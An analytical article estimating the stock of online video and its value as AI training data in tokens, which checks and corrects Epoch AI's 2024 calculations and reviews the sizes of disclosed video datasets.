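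Even with these gaps, the counts make the June traffic estimate look far too high. For the total to reach 37.5 billion hours, platforms other than YouTube would have to host about 35 billion. At its 2026 upload rate, TikTok would take 36 years to accumulate that much, even if nobody deleted a post. The August total of 10 trillion seconds (about 2.8 billion hours) is much closer, though probably too low, since TikTok's recent posts alone would add about 2 trillion seconds.

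### What goes wrong when adding platforms

Creators often post the same clip on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, so adding the platforms' totals counts it three times. The amount of distinct video lies between the total for the largest platform and the sum of them all. For example, if a fifth of TikTok's 0.6 billion reachable hours were also on YouTube, TikTok would add only 0.48 billion hours. The real overlap is unknown, but it is probably higher among professional creators than among ordinary users, who have less reason to seek an audience on several sites.

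Live streams can inflate an upload rate without adding to the stock of video. On Twitch, a live-streaming site, recordings of past streams expire unless the streamer saves them in another form. TikTok's enforcement report gives a sense of the scale. The company took action on 47 million live sessions in the second quarter of 2026, which would come to about 360 hours of video per minute if each session lasted an hour. An estimate of the stock should count only the recordings that stay online.

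Photo posts affect TikTok's total too. Steel and colleagues counted posts of all kinds, and it is unclear how they treated photo posts when calculating the mean length. If the mean covers only videos and a fifth of the posts are photos, the 2024 rate falls from 1,065 to about 850 hours per minute. If the mean already counts photo posts as zero seconds, the rate stays at 1,065.

Many platforms also restrict what people can see without an account. The TikTok sampling works because anyone who knows a post's ID can open it in a web browser. But Villalobos and colleagues class Facebook and Instagram as closed platforms, which usually require a login and show little to unregistered visitors. Much of their video would therefore fall outside a count of public video. Meta owns both platforms, so it can access video that the public total leaves out.

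## Converting hours of video into training tokens

Estimates of the video on YouTube range from 2.3 to 3.0 billion hours, a spread of about 30%. Converting those hours into tokens is far less certain, since Epoch AI's range is 2 to 290 tokens per second of video. Nearly all the uncertainty in a forecast of YouTube's video tokens therefore comes from the conversion.

### Why a second of video has no fixed number of tokens

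Text is fairly easy to convert because different tokenizers, which split it into pieces of words, produce similar numbers of tokens. Villalobos and colleagues compared several on varied material, including web pages, computer code and Chinese poetry, and always found between 2 and 5 characters per token.

Video has no comparable unit. A multimodal model, which handles images or sound as well as text, usually receives a video as a series of still frames. An encoder turns each frame into tokens, and the sound adds more:

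tokens per second = frames per second × tokens per frame + audio tokens per second

The number of tokens in a second of video depends on settings the developer chooses. Google's *Video understanding*, a guide for programmers who use its Gemini models, gives a default of one frame per second, which programmers can change. Google's *Media resolution* lists 70 tokens per frame by default, 280 for videos with small or dense text, and 25 tokens per second for sound. A second of video therefore takes 95 tokens at the default setting and 305 at the detailed one. Google's earlier documentation, which the blog post *How does Gemini process videos?* quotes, gave 258 tokens per frame and 32 per second for sound, or about 300 per second with metadata. The default has since fallen by about two thirds.

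*Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026) describes an experiment that sampled one frame every five seconds from YouTube videos. The encoder divided each 384 × 384 pixel frame into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which makes 27 × 27 = 729 patches. At one token per patch, that is about 146 tokens per second of video. Merging neighbouring patches would lower the rate.

All these rates measure how much a model has to process. Forecasters want to know how much it can learn, so they use a text-token equivalent, the number of text tokens they treat as equal to one second of video. This number can differ greatly from the processing rate because consecutive frames are often almost identical. Google says that a mode in which Gemini loads only the parts of a long video it needs is up to 88% more token-efficient and gives slightly better results. But Gemini can use the user's question to choose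 those parts, and a model in training usually has no such question.

Visual tokens may also be less useful for training than text tokens. According to The Decoder, Tong and colleagues found in 2026 that vision needs far more data than language to scale well. If so, counting each visual token as one text token overstates what video adds.

### The June 2024 calculation

Villalobos and colleagues based their rate on still images. Earlier research had estimated that an image holds at least as much information as about three tokens of text, while image encoders often use hundreds of tokens per image. They took the geometric mean of 3 and 300 (the square root of their product) to get 30 tokens per image. They then assumed that each second of video holds as much information as one independent image, which gives a rate of 30 tokens per second.

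Ten years of uploads at 500 hours per minute come to 9.46 trillion seconds, so YouTube should hold

9.46 trillion seconds × 30 tokens per second = 284 trillion tokens

The paper gives 100 trillion tokens for YouTube. Dividing 284 trillion by YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic, to cover other platforms, gives about 4,050 trillion, but the published total is 1,350 trillion. Both published figures fit a rate of 10 tokens per second. At that rate, YouTube holds 94.6 trillion tokens, which rounds to 100 trillion, and dividing 94.6 trillion by 0.07 gives 1,351 trillion.

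The paper's estimate for images does use 30 tokens per picture (10 trillion pictures come to 300 trillion tokens), so the mismatch affects only video. Villalobos and colleagues don't explain it. The rate of 10 may be left over from an earlier draft.

"Will We Run Out of Data?" projected that training sets would grow as large as the stock of public text between 2026 and 2032. It concluded that video would not change this projection much, because video amounted to about as much data as the web. That comparison does not hold at 30 tokens per second of video, which gives a total of 4,050 trillion tokens. This is about eight times the paper's estimate of 510 trillion for the indexed web (the pages that search engines list).

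Even so, the error matters less than its size suggests, because training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. If that pace continued and a video token were worth a text token, video would postpone the shortage by

years gained = log(text and video ÷ text alone) ÷ log(2.4)

The published estimate of 1,350 trillion tokens would delay a shortage of training data by about a year and a half, and 4,050 trillion would delay it by two and a half years. YouTube's 284 trillion tokens, a figure that doesn't depend on the doubtful step of dividing by traffic, would alone delay it by six months.

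### The August 2024 calculation

Two months later, Epoch AI started from 10 trillion seconds of video and about 10 trillion images, and counted each as 22 tokens:

(10 trillion + 10 trillion) × 22 = 440 trillion tokens

The article rounds this to 400 trillion. The 22 comes from an image tokenizer that Yu and colleagues published in 2024, which turns a picture of 256 × 256 pixels into 32 tokens. Each token is a choice from a dictionary of 2^11, or 2,048, entries, so it can carry at most 11 bits of information. Epoch AI assumed that a text tokenizer has 2^16, or 65,536, entries, which makes 16 bits per token. The 32 image tokens are then worth

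32 × 11 ÷ 16 = 22 text tokens

The image dictionary is 97% smaller than a text one. The 70% figure given in a footnote to the article is wrong, and is roughly the ratio of 11 bits to 16.

This adjustment puts the two kinds of token on the same scale of capacity, but it doesn't measure how useful their contents are, so a token that records the texture of a wall counts as much as one that records part of a word.

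The upper end of Epoch AI's range comes from a 2023 tokenizer that uses 256 tokens per image and a dictionary of 2^18 entries. The same adjustment raises the 256 tokens to 288, or about 290. For video, the lower end of 2 tokens per second is based on speech alone. The central value of 22 is close to 24, the geometric mean of the two ends. Epoch AI calls the whole range "an extremely rough guess".

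Two other comparisons in the article show how rough the conversion is. According to Epoch AI, a high-resolution photo takes up about 2 megabytes and a second of high-definition video about 0.2. By file size, a second of video would be worth a tenth of an image, or about 2 tokens, but the central estimate assigns 22 tokens to each. The audio comparison suggests a higher value for video instead. Epoch AI notes that neural encoders can store audio at under 1.5 kilobits per second, which it converts to just under 100 text tokens per second. By that measure, a second of a podcast would be worth over four times as much as a second of video with its soundtrack.

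### Epoch AI's high case

The article also walks through a high case for all text, images and video in 2030. It begins with 2 quadrillion tokens of text (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). To these it adds 40 trillion images and seconds of video at 100 tokens each, or 4 quadrillion. The stock then doubles by 2030, developers discard 80% of it as low quality, and they train on the rest for ten passes:

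(2 + 4) quadrillion × 2 × 0.2 × 10 = 24 quadrillion tokens

Epoch AI gives the result as about 20 quadrillion tokens. The example is only illustrative, because the published range of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens comes from a simulation that varies all of these inputs. The low end of that range covers usable data of every kind. It is a coincidence that it equals the 400 trillion tokens that images and video add in the central estimate.

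The last step is the weakest because it counts each of the ten training passes as new data. Villalobos and colleagues cite research in which repetition made a dataset at most as useful as one 3 to 15 times its size, with each further pass adding less. They capped this multiplier at 5 because reaching 15 would take an impractical number of passes. With the same cap, the high case falls to 12 quadrillion tokens.

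The filtering rate is also uncertain for video because it comes from text. Epoch AI cites FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages whose makers discarded about 85% of the tokens. In Epoch AI's median estimate for text, filtering divides the stock by five and repeating the data multiplies it by five, leaving it unchanged. In the high estimate, the two adjustments together double the stock.

### What Epoch AI concluded about data limits

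The August article was more optimistic about video than the June paper. Epoch AI judged that images, video and audio could plausibly triple the available data, and that images and video would allow training runs ten times larger than text alone. These claims are consistent under the common rule that a model's size should grow in proportion to its training data. The computing power needed then grows with the square of the data, so three times the data supports a run nine times larger.

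The central figures support less than a tripling of the data. Adding 440 trillion tokens to 500 trillion tokens of text multiplies the data by 1.9 and the size of the training run by 3.5. The tripling may come from the simulation, where high values of uncertain inputs can raise the result. Either way, Epoch AI expected electric power and chip supply to limit training before data did.

By September 2025 Epoch AI had raised its estimate again. In *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, it estimated that images, video and audio could increase the public stock of data tenfold or more, assuming existing ways of tokenizing them. With 500 trillion tokens of text and 20 trillion images and seconds of video, a tenfold increase requires 225 tokens per image or second. That is ten times the central guess from 2024, so the higher estimate probably comes from a higher conversion rate, not from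 more video.

Epoch AI acknowledged that it is unclear how to compare amounts of multimodal data and text. It concluded that human-written text might run out before 2030 but that data as a whole would not, provided that either multimodal or synthetic (AI-generated) data proves worth training on. Multimodal data meets this condition only if training on more video improves a model about as much as training on more text.

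### Redoing the conversion for 2.45 billion hours

A total of 2.45 billion hours, near the lower end of the estimates for YouTube, is 8.8 trillion seconds. The table shows how many tokens that would produce at each of the rates above and at the rate for speech alone.

| Tokens per second | Basis | Trillion tokens on YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 18 |
| 4 to 5 | Constant speech, at most | 35 to 44 |
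| 10 | Rate that fits the totals published in June 2024 | 88 |
| 22 | Central guess of August 2024 | 194 |
| 30 | Rate stated in June 2024 | 265 |
| 95 | Gemini's default | 838 |
| 290 | High end of Epoch AI's range | 2,560 |
| 305 | Gemini's detailed setting | 2,690 |

At 2 tokens per second of video, YouTube would add less than 4% to the 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web. It would add 39% at 22 tokens per second, and would more than double the total at Gemini's default rate.

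The estimate for speech is the easiest to interpret, because a transcript is ordinary text. Villalobos and colleagues reason that people speak at 100 to 160 words per minute, so speech can't exceed 4 or 5 tokens per second. That limit is generous, since 160 words per minute is only 3.6 tokens per second at three quarters of a word per token. Constant talking at that speed in every video would produce 31 trillion tokens. In the random sample from 2022, 40% of videos had music and no voice-over. If those videos are as long as the others on average, removing them lowers the total to 19 trillion, and pauses would lower it further. The largest text datasets that Epoch AI knew of in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, so transcribing all of YouTube would yield roughly one more dataset of that size, before any filtering.

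Informal estimates usually use the same method. A commenter on the forum post *forecasting ml benchmarks in 2023* multiplied 500 hours per minute by ten years and a guess of 10 tokens per second, which gave about 90 trillion tokens for YouTube. That is close to the figure published in June 2024. Another comment on the post estimates 100 trillion tokens for Twitch, based on 100,000 simultaneous streams over perhaps five years. At 10 tokens per second, that works out to about 150 trillion, and it includes streams that are no longer online.

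Unit errors are easy to make in these calculations, but a rough check catches most of them. YouTube's 2.45 billion hours of video are 147 billion minutes, so an estimate of 150 billion hours almost certainly confuses the two units. Uploading that much at 500 hours per minute would take 570 years. A dropped zero in the upload rate is just as easy to detect, because fifteen years at 50 hours per minute produce 24 billion minutes of video, while 500 hours per minute produce 237 billion. Epoch AI made a similar error in a footnote about podcasts, where it multiplied 30 million podcasts by ten minutes and three tokens per second and got 2.7 billion tokens instead of 54 billion.

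### How much video developers can use

The datasets researchers have disclosed contain a tiny share of this video. The largest open one is LAION-BVD, for which Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) downloaded 80 million videos totaling 13.5 million hours. That is about 0.55% of the 2.45 billion hours, although 2.9% of the videos come from Vimeo and Dailymotion. The largest earlier collection in their comparison, InternVid, has 760,000 hours, or 0.03%.

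To find the videos, they extracted 1.3 billion links from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used 2,000 virtual servers and a network of home internet connections to try 130 million of these links, and about 60% worked. If the remaining links worked as often and led to videos of the same average length, the full list would yield about 130 million hours, only 5% of the hours on YouTube.

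A collection built from links also differs from a random sample. The mean video length in LAION-BVD is 10.1 minutes, close to the 10.25 minutes in the 2022 sample of YouTube, but the median is 3.5 minutes, compared with about 1.1 minutes in the YouTube sample. Very short videos that few people watch are probably less likely to be linked from other websites.

Processing discards much of the downloaded video. Hochlehnert and colleagues turned a random sample of 2.4 million videos into 55 million captioned clips totaling 168,000 hours. At the mean video length, the originals would total about 400,000 hours, so only around 40% remained. The researchers excluded videos under 10 seconds or over 30 minutes, along with clips in which almost nothing moved. The 30-minute limit alone removes at least a fifth of the hours, because nearly 7.5% of the videos last half an hour or more. Developers who want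 long videos could keep those hours, so the loss is a poor measure of how much video is worthless for training.

Other projects report their data in tokens, which makes the hours of video hard to work out. The training data for *WeMM-Video* (2026), an open model that processes video and sound, totals about 1.2 trillion tokens, 45.4% of them from combined audio and video. Those 545 billion tokens would represent 1.6 million hours at Gemini's default rate, or 6.9 million at 22 tokens per second. Both estimates are less than 0.3% of the hours on YouTube. *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* used 64.4 billion visual tokens, or at least 123,000 hours if each frame took no more than 729 tokens.

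Hochlehnert and colleagues think the main obstacle is the computing power, storage and engineering needed to download and process video, since billions of videos are public. But they note that the large platforms can restrict access, as YouTube increasingly does. Lists of videos also go out of date. Of the about 20 million YouTube videos in the collection used for the mid-training experiment, 17 million were still online.

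Epoch AI thought in 2024 that copyright was unlikely to reduce the volume of training data by much, partly because individual authors rarely have the means to sue and large publishers can sell licences. This argument is weaker for video because YouTube hosts billions of hours of it and can block downloads without going to court. YouTube's owner, Google, develops Gemini and doesn't have to collect the videos from outside.

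Epoch AI left synthetic data out of its 2024 estimates, noting that models that rely on it too heavily may get worse. Any count of new uploads includes AI-generated clips, so a forecaster who projects the future stock of video from upload rates would have to subtract those clips to match Epoch AI's definition.

Developers could also record new video instead of collecting uploads. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the 7 billion image sensors manufactured in 2020 could record 2 × 10^17 seconds of video in a year, more than 20,000 times the amount on YouTube. Most of that footage would be of very little use, since phone cameras are in pockets for much of the day.
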